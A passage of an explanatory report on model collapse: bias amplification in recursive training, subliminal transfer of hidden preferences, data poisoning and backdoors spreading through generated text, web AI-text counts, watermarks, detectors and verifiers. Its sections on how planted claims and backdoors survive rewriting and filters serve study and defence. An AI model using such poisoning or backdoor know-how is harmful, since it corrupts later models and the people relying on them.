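In the researchers' random simulations, too, the urn converged towards sending everyone to the first area.

Residents also report crime to the police, wherever the patrols are. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, the researchers' formula gives a long-run share of about 60 percent, which is only slightly too high. But this result assumes that residents of both areas report crime at the true rate, and Ensign and colleagues doubt that they do.

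Their remedy is to discard records from an area in proportion to how often police go there. Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10 percent, and police spend 900 days in one and 100 in the other. They record 90 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. If they drop 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, nine records from each area remain. The remedy requires no change to the prediction software, but somebody has to know how the software's decisions influenced the data, and a translation company rarely knows this about a web page.

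The researchers also ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol, a program that police used in Los Angeles and other cities. Without the filter, the share of patrols it assigned to each area fluctuated wildly and didn't settle at the correct level. With the filter, the shares varied around that level. The simulations used estimated crime rates and don't show what happened to real patrols in any city.

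### When a bias grows

Bias doesn't have to grow just because a model trains on its own output. According to *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023), the amount of growth depends closely on whether the model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Suppose that 70 percent of a translation service's real examples render "doctor" in German as the masculine *Arzt* and the rest as the feminine *Ärztin*. A model that reproduces these frequencies leaves the balance as it was. A model that always chooses the likelier word writes *Arzt* every time. If half of the next training set is generated, the masculine share becomes

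0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 100% = 85%

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) reports experiments in which models learned from earlier models' outputs over many generations. In one set of experiments, a fixed image generator supplied pictures, and each classifier labelled them to train the next one. Two of the datasets consisted of digits in two colours, with the colours representing social groups. Accuracy on these datasets fell by 10 to 15 percent over 40 generations, and the classifiers' treatment of the two groups became less equal.

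In another set, the image generators also trained on one another's output. With CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the minority group's share of the generated faces eventually fell to zero. It was hard to predict who would gain from such a change. One sequence of digit generators drifted towards a shape like an 8, which happened to be in the class the researchers had defined as beneficial.

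A team could easily miss these problems if it tested each model against its predecessor's outputs. When Wyllie and colleagues compared each classifier with its predecessor's labels instead of the original data, it appeared nearly 100 percent accurate and almost perfectly fair. A company would make the same mistake if it measured its new translation model against the old model's translations.

Making half of the training data real greatly slowed the damage. But the real data can change too, because people whom a model serves badly may stop using it and so stop contributing data. Wyllie and colleagues simulated this and found that some unfairness remained. When they chose more balanced training batches, the classifiers became fairer on three datasets but not on the fourth, FairFace, because the original generator produced too few adequate faces of several racial groups to choose from.

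*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) later found a similar pattern in text, using a language model with half a billion parameters and 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. In each of five rounds, the model read the first 30 tokens of a biography and wrote the rest, and then trained on the results. A measure of how much the model's ability to recognize someone's profession depended on their gender rose from 13.2 to 19.4. Existing associations got stronger, with the model increasingly favouring women when recognizing nurses and men when recognizing professors.

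The paper's main claim is that bias increases before the usual signs of model collapse appear. It cites an improvement in perplexity from 16.1 to 10.6 as evidence, but this isn't very convincing because perplexity was measured on each round's own training text, much of which the model had written itself. The scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, support the claim better. In the first round, the gap rose to 15.8 while the MMLU score hardly moved, from 42.1 to 42.0. By the fifth round, the score had fallen to 32.1, so the model was getting worse in general by then.

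The bias also didn't always keep growing. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real ones, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and was back at 13.5 by the fifth. Over the five rounds, the model's accuracy at recognizing professions fell from 80 to 72 percent, so it may simply have become worse for everybody. These results come from one small model and one collection of English biographies, which isn't enough to tell which outcome is more typical.

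### Preferences hidden in numbers

The *Arzt* example involves a bias that an inspector can see by counting words. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described transfers that an inspector would probably miss, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues explain and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, train a student model on the remaining lists, and ask the student about its favourite animal. The student sometimes names the cat, although the word never appeared in those lists.

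Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, they found it for only four animals (cats, penguins, pandas and the phoenix). Nief and colleagues produced it for more animals. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers to questions about its preferences. After it trained on 10,000 lists from a wolf-loving teacher, the figure rose to 50.4 percent in one of their set-ups. It fell to 12.9 percent when they removed the standard opening instruction, "You are Qwen", which had been present during training.

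The effect depends mostly on the teacher and the student starting from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, called vectors. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's vectors in roughly one direction, which slightly changes the random numbers it generates. By learning to imitate those numbers, the student acquires nearly the same shift. The student represents concepts in the same way as the teacher, so the shift also gives it a preference for cats.

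Their experiments support this account. When they cancelled the shift inside the teacher but kept the instruction, the student learned almost nothing about the animal. They also compared Qwen with OLMo, a model from a different family. OLMo became worse at predicting the numbers Qwen produced under a preference when they applied OLMo's version of that preference. Training on those numbers would therefore presumably not push a different model toward the preference.

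Researchers disagree about how much the effect matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a lightweight training method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The effect disappeared in their tests when they retrained the whole model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found a large difference between the two methods. With about 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87 percent of the time, and a fully retrained student 3 percent. But full retraining did pass on the preference when they used far more lists. The effect is therefore hard to dismiss as only a by-product of adapters, which many developers use anyway.

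*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the result to models with 2 to 7 billion parameters that also process images, and finds that more data from the teacher strengthens the effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that a teacher's preference could also affect the student's liking for related colours. A developer who checks only for the original preference could therefore miss some of the change.

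In all these experiments, the researchers chose the teacher's preference. A company that trains the same base model every year on the previous version's output would meet the main condition for passing on such a preference. If the company switched to another base model, the new model would probably not pick up most of the hidden preferences, but it could still learn any errors stated openly in the output.

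### Does poison reach a second model?

Some poison clearly survives when a model rewrites it, including about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims in Graf and colleagues' tests. If every round of rewriting kept two-thirds and nobody planted any more, about 13 percent would remain after five rounds:

(2/3)^5 ≈ 0.13

The true figure may well be higher, because a claim that survives one paraphrase will probably survive the next. A model can also repeat a claim in many new documents, which would offset the losses.

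Backdoors should spread less easily in this way, because they act only when the trigger is present. Suppose the trigger occurs in one request in a million and the next training set includes ten million of the model's answers. Only about ten answers would show the planted behaviour, far fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed. A backdoor whose trigger people often use by chance would spread more easily, but developers would also be more likely to notice it. Backdoors may also spread subliminally, since *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which they passed from teacher to student that way.

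Filtering doesn't reliably stop a planted preference either. Feng and colleagues describe work by Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which such a preference survived filters meant to remove it and reached a model with a different base, which seemed to contradict the rule about shared base models. Other researchers then found faint traces of the preference in the meaning of the filtered text, and people and AI judges could often identify them. The preference was probably not hidden in the way the preference for cats was, and better filters might have caught it. Even so, Feng and colleagues found some weak transfer of number-based preferences between different base models, so the rule isn't absolute.

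A hidden preference can spread without generated text. Feng and colleagues also studied a case in which a biased model only selects examples from an existing dataset, and a student model trained on those examples picks up the bias. A developer who excluded all generated text would still face this risk if a model had chosen which human-written text to keep.

Nobody seems to have documented a case in which poison passed from one commercial model to another through generated data. Such cases would be hard to trace, which may partly explain why none are known. Wyllie and colleagues mention one observed case of pollution, in which unrealistic AI images of baby peacocks came to dominate the search results for real peachicks. A crawler could easily collect those images, but their presence in search results doesn't show that a later model learned from them.

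### When poison turns into pollution

McGraw distinguishes poisoning from pollution by intent. This distinction works well for a page that somebody has just written, but it becomes unclear once a model has copied the page. Suppose the competitor from the earlier example plants 300 pages that translate a brand name as an insult, and the translation service learns to do the same. Hotels and shops then use the service and publish 5,000 pages with the insult on them. The competitor meant harm, but the hotels and shops didn't know about it. Whether the 5,000 pages count as pollution or poison depends on whether one considers the intent of their publishers or of the competitor who introduced the error.

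The competitor can also stop after planting the first 300 pages, because the service's customers will spread the content further. The number of planted documents is therefore a poor measure of the attack's size, much as the ten fabricated crime records did lasting damage in the urn. However, a loop can only repeat what the first model has learned.

The difference affects how a company cleans up. If the translation service finds the competitor's 300 pages and deletes them, it removes less than 6 percent of the false examples:

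300 / 5,300 ≈ 5.7%

To find the others, its engineers would have to search for the mistranslation or know which pages contain the service's output. If they only checked for suspicious publishers, they would probably keep the pages, because the publishers are ordinary hotels and shops.

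## How much generated data reaches training sets, and has it harmed models in use?

About a tenth of English web pages now show signs of AI authorship, and about a third of recent ones do, but outsiders don't know how much of this text reaches training sets. Nobody seems to have shown publicly that training on it has harmed a model in use, but existing tests could easily miss harm to how models handle rare languages, facts or styles.

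### Counts of generated pages

Estimates of AI text on the web range from a few percent of pages to three-quarters, mostly because researchers count different things. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web that developers use for training text. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive instead. Graphite, a marketing agency, counted only articles. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) reported a count by Law's employer, Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software.

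| Count | Sample | What counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 English pages of any age, July 2026 | Signs of AI writing or editing | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in that sample with a date after ChatGPT's release | Signs of AI writing or editing | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English pages, mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% |
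| Graphite | Articles from the first quarter of 2026 | AI-generated | 49.9% |
| Law | 900,000 new English pages, one per domain, April 2025 | Entirely AI | 2.5% |
| Law | The same 900,000 pages | Any AI text | 74.2% |

Pew Research Center's full sample has 490,000 pages, 10,000 from each of 49 crawls since January 2021. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and the team counted every page that scored at least 0.2. The 35 percent figure is based on far fewer pages because, according to Pew, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date in their code. That leaves at most about 1,500 of the 10,000 pages in a crawl, and some of those are older than ChatGPT. The dated pages also aren't a random selection.

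Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably by mistake in nearly every case. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96 percent of them. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because both detectors labeled most pages human. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. These figures imply that the detectors agreed on slightly fewer than half of the pages that at least one of them flagged. The detectors flagged reasonably similar numbers of pages overall, so Pew's trend is more reliable than its classification of any single page.

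Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, independently tested the June 2026 version of the commercial detector. The detector flagged none of 495 human passages and all 297 passages that models had written from a simple prompt, but it missed 10 percent of the model-written passages that imitated a particular author. Epoch didn't test AI text that a person had edited, which is probably common on the web.

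Dolezal and colleagues used a Pangram detector, as Pew did, so their result is not fully independent confirmation of Pew's. In their own tests, the detector made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words, but they used only 20 human and 20 AI texts for each range of lengths. They also estimated the share among pages new in mid-2025, while Pew's 35 percent pools pages from more than three and a half years.

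The AI-generated share measured by Graphite rose to 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's launch and has stayed at about half since January 2025, according to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026). Graphite's 2026 count used three detectors, whereas its October 2025 count used only Surfer, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Graphite did not try to count AI drafts that people had edited. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* puts the latest figure at 49.9 percent and notes that Pew, Graphite and Dolezal and colleagues all rely on Pangram in some form, so a weakness in that detector could affect all three.

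### What "contains AI text" leaves out

The Ahrefs study has the largest sample, but its headline result is the least informative. It used Ahrefs' own detector, which the company was about to release to customers, and Law gave no error rate. In a later comparison of detectors on nine texts, Ahrefs' tool rated three human-written texts as 0, 2 and 6 percent AI, and three half-AI texts as 13, 32 and 70 percent. If any score above zero makes a page "mixed", two of those three human texts would count as containing AI.

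Even with a perfect detector, "mixed" could mean one generated sentence or 99 percent of the page. Law split most of the mixed pages into three bands: 25.9 percent had moderate AI use (11 to 40 percent of the page), 20.5 percent substantial use (41 to 70 percent) and 15.5 percent dominant use (71 to 99 percent). If these are shares of all pages, another 9.8 percent of pages had 10 percent AI text or less. Taking roughly the middle of each band, and assuming that all pages are equally long, the AI share of the text would be

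2.5% × 1 + 9.8% × 0.05 + 25.9% × 0.25 + 20.5% × 0.55 + 15.5% × 0.85 ≈ 34%

The same survey can therefore support a figure of 2.5, 34 or 74 percent. None of these figures distinguishes pages where a chatbot generated the content from pages where it only corrected the grammar. A corrected page may lose a regional idiom, but its facts still come from the person who wrote it.

### What survives the filters

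Developers discard most of what they crawl, so the share of generated pages on the web can differ greatly from the share in a training set. *FineWeb* describes an open dataset that Hugging Face built from Common Crawl. For a stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, the company used a classifier to rate how educational each text was and filtered out 92 percent of the data.

Suppose 10 percent of crawled pages are model-generated. If a filter keeps them at half the rate it keeps human-written pages, they make up about 5 percent of the filtered data. If it keeps them at twice the rate, they make up 18 percent.

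Quality filters may favour generated text. *GneissWeb* (2025) explains that the FineWeb-Edu classifier learned from ratings by a language model. GneissWeb's developers trained a classifier with 190,000 model-written documents as examples of good text. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), the developers of another dataset, DCLM, used model-written answers as good examples and raw web pages as bad ones. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that an educational classifier gives a text a higher score when it is rephrased in the style of Wikipedia. Chatbots tend to write tidy explanatory prose, so their text may also score higher.

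Filters remove most nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of meaningless pages written by a simple statistical word generator rather than a language model. When the researchers reproduced FineWeb's filters, 3 percent of archived maze pages passed. Two of the crawls used to build FineWeb had captured 36 maze pages. The researchers searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls and found one maze page, which FineWeb's language filter had rated as English with a confidence of 0.985.

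That example traces one page from the web to a released training set, but it provides little evidence about fluent text. Nobody seems to have published a count of how much chatbot text enters a developer's filters and how much passes through. A developer who favoured university and government sites would collect much less of it, since Pew's detector flagged 9.4 percent of pages on .com domains in the first half of 2026 but about 1 percent on .edu and .gov domains.

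Developers add some generated text to training sets on purpose. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. They argue that filters that remove 90 percent of the data leave too little for long training runs of around 15 trillion tokens, so they relied less on hand-written filtering rules and had a model rephrase text to produce more training material. A count of AI-generated pages on the web wouldn't include this text. Rephrasing starts from an existing document, so it probably keeps more information than asking a model to write from memory, but it can also keep the document's mistakes, as Graf and colleagues found with planted claims.

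### Are generated pages worse?

Recursive pollution in BIML's sense requires generated pages to contain errors that later models can learn. Dolezal and colleagues had people check factual claims from their sampled pages and found no significant rise in errors as the AI share grew. Fifty people checked five articles each, so they covered at most 250 articles across 33 monthly samples, or fewer than eight a month. With so few articles, they could easily have missed a moderate change in the error rate, so the result is weak evidence that errors stayed level.

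They did find a loss of variety in meaning. Generated and AI-assisted pages were 33 percent more similar in meaning to one another than other pages, based on a comparison of numerical representations of the texts. Both averages were very low (0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where 1 means identical), because random web pages have little in common. Similarity across all pages also rose with the AI share from month to month. The researchers found no significant loss of variety in writing style, although 83 percent of the Americans they surveyed believed there had been one.

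A more uniform web might make models more uniform, but the finding covers only the web text and does not yet show an effect on any model trained on it.

### Models trained on newer crawls

In the most direct public test of harm, from 2024, Hugging Face trained two models on each of 96 web crawls. Each model had 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on 27 billion tokens of lightly filtered text. The team also counted words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". These terms appeared at a roughly constant rate until early 2023 and then became much more frequent, yet models trained on the newest crawls did well on benchmarks. Hugging Face concluded that the generated text was at least not doing drastic harm, and might even be helping.

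This evidence is dated, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on crawls from 2025 or 2026. Pew's detector flagged 3.8 percent of .com pages in the first half of 2024 and 9.4 percent two years later. Crawls also differ in other ways that could hide a small amount of damage, and Hugging Face couldn't explain why some older ones produced much worse models. The team also doubted whether its result would hold for much larger training runs.

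*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes another series of models trained on dated text, with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. The series provides little evidence about whether generated text has harmed models, because each version continues training from the previous one on additional text. The benefit of that extra training could hide damage from the generated text.

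### Have models become more alike?

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured variety in models that people actually use. They asked 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, about 155 topics in 200 different ways. They then split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. Their measure of variety is

diversity = e^(−Σ p ln p)

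where *p* is each group's share of the claims. Four equally common claims give a diversity of 4. If one claim makes up 97 percent and three others 1 percent each, it is about 1.2.

Diversity rose substantially over the three years in nearly all the model families. This is evidence against a general loss of variety, although changes in training could have offset some loss. Every model still offered less variety than the first 40 Google results for the same topic. Generated training data isn't necessarily the cause of that gap, because a model can favour common claims even if people wrote all its training data. The researchers ran the Google searches in January 2026, so some of those pages may have been generated too.

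*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) recounts other researchers' finding that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, more alike than people's answers are. This similarity might be a sign of a feedback loop in which models have been learning from one another. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) looked for the stage of training at which it arises. In four open models, it was already strong after fine-tuning on example answers, before any training on people's preferences.

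Fortier and colleagues tried to change the metaphors a model uses most by fine-tuning it on about a thousand examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. When they asked for a metaphor about time, the model compared it to a river in 48 percent of its answers and did not adopt the sandwich comparison. The model needed five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor to adopt it, but only one copy of a metaphor it already favoured. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly reveals preferences from the earlier training on general text. Similar answers are therefore poor evidence of a feedback loop, because they did not test whether those preferences came from generated web pages, and a metaphor's frequency in the training text did not predict them by itself.

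### Rising scores and rare cases

Models' general capability has kept rising. The best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If generated text were causing a general collapse that developers couldn't prevent, these scores should have stalled or fallen by now.

Improved benchmark scores don't show that generated text is harmless. Developers also used better training methods and more computing power, and the models might have improved faster on cleaner data. An average score can also hide worse performance on rare cases. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, five of them about Greenlandic. A model that could no longer answer any of those five would score at most half a percentage point lower, and a small improvement elsewhere would cancel that out.

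Small languages seem especially exposed, given what Thompson and colleagues found about machine translation on the web. Pew, Ahrefs and Dolezal and colleagues all counted only English pages, so their figures don't measure the share of generated text in Greenlandic or Yoruba. Wright and colleagues found that on topics tied to a particular country, models reflected English-language knowledge more than knowledge in the local language. A shortage of local text could explain this without a feedback loop. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) argues that collapse in language is likely to be subtle and hard to detect, and that the loss of rare forms is the main concern.

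### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing experiment would change only the generated text. A developer could build two training sets from one recent crawl, matched in size, languages and topics. One would keep the generated pages, and the other would replace them with human-written pages. The developer would train several models on each set and test them on facts, idioms and languages, grouped by how often they occurred in text from before ChatGPT. If the models trained on generated pages did worse mainly on the rarest groups, that would be good evidence of damage to the tail of the distribution. A similar drop in every group would suggest general harm.

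The detector would miss some generated pages, which would stay in the supposedly clean set and make the damage look smaller. The developer could instead add text known to come from a model, though this text might not resemble what people publish. A single comparison also wouldn't show whether the damage compounds. To test that, the developer would have to repeat the experiment over several generations, using each generation's models to write part of the next training set.

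A university could probably afford to run such a test on a few small models. Hugging Face's 192 small models took just over 60,000 hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips, or a little more than 310 hours each. McGraw's objection that hardly anyone could afford the test may still hold for the largest models. Small models retain few rare facts to begin with, however, so somebody would eventually have to run the experiment at a larger scale. A leading developer that did so with its own filtered data would first have to count the generated pages in it, and could publish that number too.

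## How can generated data be kept out of training, or checked before it goes in?

Developers can try to exclude model-written text, or include it after checking its quality. Exclusion works best when the text carries a mark or a record of its origin, which most web text doesn't. Checking works best when it doesn't depend on the model that wrote the text. Even a perfect exclusion filter would discard correct machine translations and keep wrong human ones, which a perfect quality check would not do.

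### What Google found in its own data

McGraw and colleagues left it unclear whether Google Translate had trained on its own translations. *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, 2011), a paper by Google researchers, shows that the danger was real, but not that it caused damage. The researchers looked for a way to keep a company's own translations out of the training data for its next models. They warned that a system that mines the web for examples could learn from its own output and reinforce the errors of earlier versions.

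To estimate the size of the problem, they used mining software to collect web pages that exist in two languages. They then searched the pages' source code for plug-ins that automatically translate a site and publish the result. Pages with these plug-ins supplied 50.6 percent of the Tagalog–English material, 44.5 percent of the Hindi–English and 41.9 percent of the Galician–English, the three highest shares. The count may include translations from competitors such as Bing, but it leaves out any that somebody pasted into a page by hand.

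The translation system in their experiments was trained on pages found by the same mining method, and Hindi was one of its languages. Much of its Hindi training data was probably machine-made, unless the engineers had removed the plug-in pages first. Venugopal and colleagues don't report that Google Translate got worse because of this, or that Google used the watermark they proposed.

### A mark made of word choices

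A watermark is a statistical signal in a model's output that software can recognize later. Venugopal and colleagues had their translation system produce 100 alternatives for each sentence, assuming that several would be about equally good. A secret hash function turned each alternative into a string of ones and zeros. Ordinary text produces roughly equal numbers of each. The system chose alternatives with more ones than usual, so a document full of its translations had a surplus of ones that no reader would notice.

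To test a document, an engineer hashes its sentences into binary digits, counts the ones and works out how often unmarked text would have at least that many by chance. If 56 percent of the digits are ones, about one unmarked text in seven would have at least that high a share when there are 100 digits, but fewer than one in 10,000 would when there are 1,000. An engineer can therefore detect a watermark much more reliably in a long page than in a single sentence.

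The engineer also chooses the false-alarm rate in advance by deciding how large a surplus to require. Venugopal and colleagues aimed for 5 percent and measured rates of 1.8 to 7.5 percent in four languages. With marking that lowered the BLEU score by 0.2 points (the French system scored 26.45), they recognized 85 percent of the marked French text and over 90 percent of the marked Arabic, Hindi and Turkish text.

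These figures are for unedited translations. Changing one word gives a sentence a completely different hash, so the researchers also tried hashing overlapping runs of three to five words. A 20-word sentence contains 51 such runs, and replacing a word in the middle changes only 12 of them. Hashing runs instead of sentences lowered the share of marked French text they recognized from 85 to 77 percent. Hashing single words would withstand editing even better, but common words recur constantly and always produce the same digits, which caused many false alarms.

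The method does not protect against changes throughout a text. In 2011, Venugopal and colleagues reasonably expected such changes to spoil the translation or be easy to spot, but a language model can now rephrase a whole page fluently. Developers also rephrase web text to get more training material, as NVIDIA did. If they do this before checking for watermarks, they may erase the marks they need to find.

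### Marks from some models but not others

Newer watermarks for language models use the same principle, usually by making some possible next words slightly more likely according to a secret key. Google puts one, SynthID, into text from its Gemini chatbot. But developers have not widely adopted watermarks, as Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues noted in *ForTIFAI* (2025).

A watermark covers only the models whose owners cooperate. Anyone can run an open model without one, and text generated before the watermark was introduced stays online. Venugopal and colleagues wanted a mark that nobody could detect without access to their system. This secrecy makes the mark harder to remove, but it also prevents other developers from using it to filter out generated text.

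Suppose a crawler collects a million documents, 300,000 of them generated by models. The developer can read the watermarks of the models that wrote 60 percent of the generated documents, and the watermark test recognizes 85 percent of those. The developer then removes 153,000 generated documents and misses 147,000. Even with no false alarms, about 17 percent of the remaining documents are generated.

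Article 50 of the EU AI Act should increase the amount of marked text. It requires companies that provide systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect its artificial origin. The marks must be effective, robust and compatible with other systems as far as technically feasible. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, although the amendments that postponed the Act's high-risk rules appear to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026.

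The article doesn't require anyone to keep marked text out of a training set. It also exempts systems that only help with standard editing or that don't substantially change the user's material or its meaning. A translation is supposed to preserve meaning, so a translation company could argue that the marking duty doesn't apply to it. If so, the kind of text that filled Google's Tagalog collection could go unmarked.

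### Records and dates

A provenance record lists where data came from and how people or software have changed it. The search for translation plug-ins used this kind of information to identify half of the Tagalog material as machine-made, without anyone having to judge individual sentences.

Records of how data was produced work particularly well inside a company. If the translation service stores the model's name and version with every sentence it logs, a team that finds the logs two years later can exclude them with one query. The same applies to data that a developer generates on purpose. But the record is usually lost when a customer copies the translation onto a website. For images and video, the Content Credentials standard attaches a signed record to the file, but a screenshot doesn't include that record. Even an accurate record can be too vague to show that a model was involved.

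A simpler way to exclude chatbot text is to filter by date. An archive of the web from before November 2022 can't contain anything written by ChatGPT. The developer has to use the date the archive collected the page, because a website can display a false date.

An old snapshot may still contain generated text, though. Google's figures date from 2011, so for some languages even a ten-year-old snapshot may be full of machine translation, probably worse than today's. A snapshot from 2020 is a good reserve of human-written English essays but could be a poor one of human-translated Tagalog sentence pairs. A model trained only on text from 2020 would also have to translate the names of newer medicines it had never seen.

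### What a detector throws away

A detector guesses from the text itself whether a model wrote it, so it doesn't need a mark or a record. Suppose the developer runs one on the same million documents. It recognizes 90 percent of the generated documents and wrongly flags 5 percent of the human ones. The filtered collection then contains

generated: 300,000 × 0.10 = 30,000

human: 700,000 × 0.95 = 665,000

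The developer keeps 695,000 documents, of which 4.3 percent are generated, down from 30 percent. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula for strong model collapse, the lowest possible error depends on the square of the generated share, so this reduction would lower that minimum by a factor of almost 50. That assumes the 30,000 generated documents the detector missed are no worse than the ones it caught.

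The filter wrongly removes 35,000 human documents, and the harm depends on which ones. Suppose 7,000 of the human documents contain regional or otherwise unusual writing, and the detector flags half of them. The overall false-alarm rate can still be 5 percent, but the collection loses 3,500 documents from the tail of the distribution, which is some of the damage the filter was meant to prevent.

Not every detector would make this mistake. A detector that flags predictable wording might keep a dialect poem and discard a weather report or a plain text by someone writing in a second language. A detector trained on examples could misclassify any writing unlike those examples. The developer can find out which kinds of text a detector wrongly flags only by measuring false alarms separately for each kind.

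A detector also becomes less useful as the share of generated text falls. If only 5 percent of the million documents were generated, the same detector would remove 45,000 generated documents and 47,500 human ones. A more accurate detector would remove fewer human documents. The commercial detector that Epoch AI tested flagged none of 495 human passages, but with a sample of that size its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.6 percent. At that rate, it would remove 4,200 of the 700,000 human documents, and the rate for dialects or small languages could be much higher.

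### When a checker helps

A verifier judges generated examples one by one and keeps those it considers good. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, start from the idea that it is easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. The effect of a verifier on the data follows from a simple formula:

correct share afterwards = a × k / (a × k + (1 − a) × m)

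Here *a* is the share of examples that were correct before filtering, *k* is the share of correct examples that the verifier keeps, and *m* is the share of wrong ones that it keeps. Suppose 80 percent of generated translations are correct, and the verifier keeps 90 percent of the correct ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Of the translations it keeps, 92 percent are correct. The verifier raises the correct share whenever *k* is larger than *m*.

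Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues show why a moderately accurate verifier can be enough. In their mathematical model, a simple classifier learns to sort points into two classes from generated labels. With plenty of data, it can learn the right boundary as long as the verifier keeps more correct labels than wrong ones. For example, if only 40 percent of the labels are correct, a verifier that keeps 80 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones is good enough, because it leaves 32 correct labels for every 24 wrong ones. In experiments on calculating properties of matrices and summarizing news, imperfect verifiers could also prevent collapse.

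The threshold of one half applies to classifiers, not to generated text. A classifier can average out scattered mistakes, but a translation model learns to reproduce the mixture it sees. If 43 percent of its examples of a phrase are wrong, as in the classifier example, it will often get the phrase wrong. Systematic mistakes are also harder to deal with than scattered ones. A verifier that always accepts a particular mistranslated idiom gives no protection against it, even if the verifier is right about nearly everything else.

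A verifier that identifies errors correctly can still reduce variety. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) cites the evidence that verification can prevent collapse, but it also cites Qiao and colleagues (2026), who showed that selection can speed up collapse when the selected data is biased. For example, suppose *Moin* makes up 1 percent of the greetings, and a verifier trained mostly on standard German keeps 30 percent of the examples with *Moin* and 90 percent of the others. The remaining greetings are all correct, but one round of selection cuts the share of *Moin* to about 0.34 percent, and a second round cuts it to about 0.11 percent.

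Generated data can pass on unwanted traits without containing any error that a verifier could find. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives the example of subliminal learning, in which a model that preferred owls passed this preference to another model through data unrelated to owls. A record of which model wrote the data would help more than a verifier here, because the effect is much weaker when the two models have different base models.

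### When a model judges itself

Using a model to check its own output is convenient, but the checks can get worse as the output does. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested this on four code-generating models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a review policy selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selection without adding any new human-written code.

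The researchers accepted everything under one policy and, under another, only programs that Python could compile, meaning the code was grammatically valid. A third set of rules concerned length and repetition. For self-review, the model wrote 20,000 programs and the researchers kept a quarter of them, choosing either those most predictable to the model or those for which it most strongly preferred the word "good" to "bad".

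The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of programming problems, and each score is the share of attempts that passed the tests.

| Review | Selected programs that ran, round 5 | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | – | 37.2% | 58.2% |
| None | 33.4% | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Compile check | 89.8% | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| Model judges "good" or "bad" | 32.0% | 12.2% | 7.1% |

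By the fifth round, programs selected by self-review were no more likely to run than unreviewed ones. With the compile check, programs in the training data were far more likely to run, but the model still lost most of its ability. A compile check can't detect a program that is syntactically correct but does the wrong thing, and by the fifth round it rejected only about 10 percent of candidates.

Song and colleagues call the failure of self-review a "rubber stamp". They prove that if a model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write, training on the outputs it selects is equivalent to training on all its outputs. In the clearest case they report, the model's approval of its own programs rose while the programs' correctness fell.

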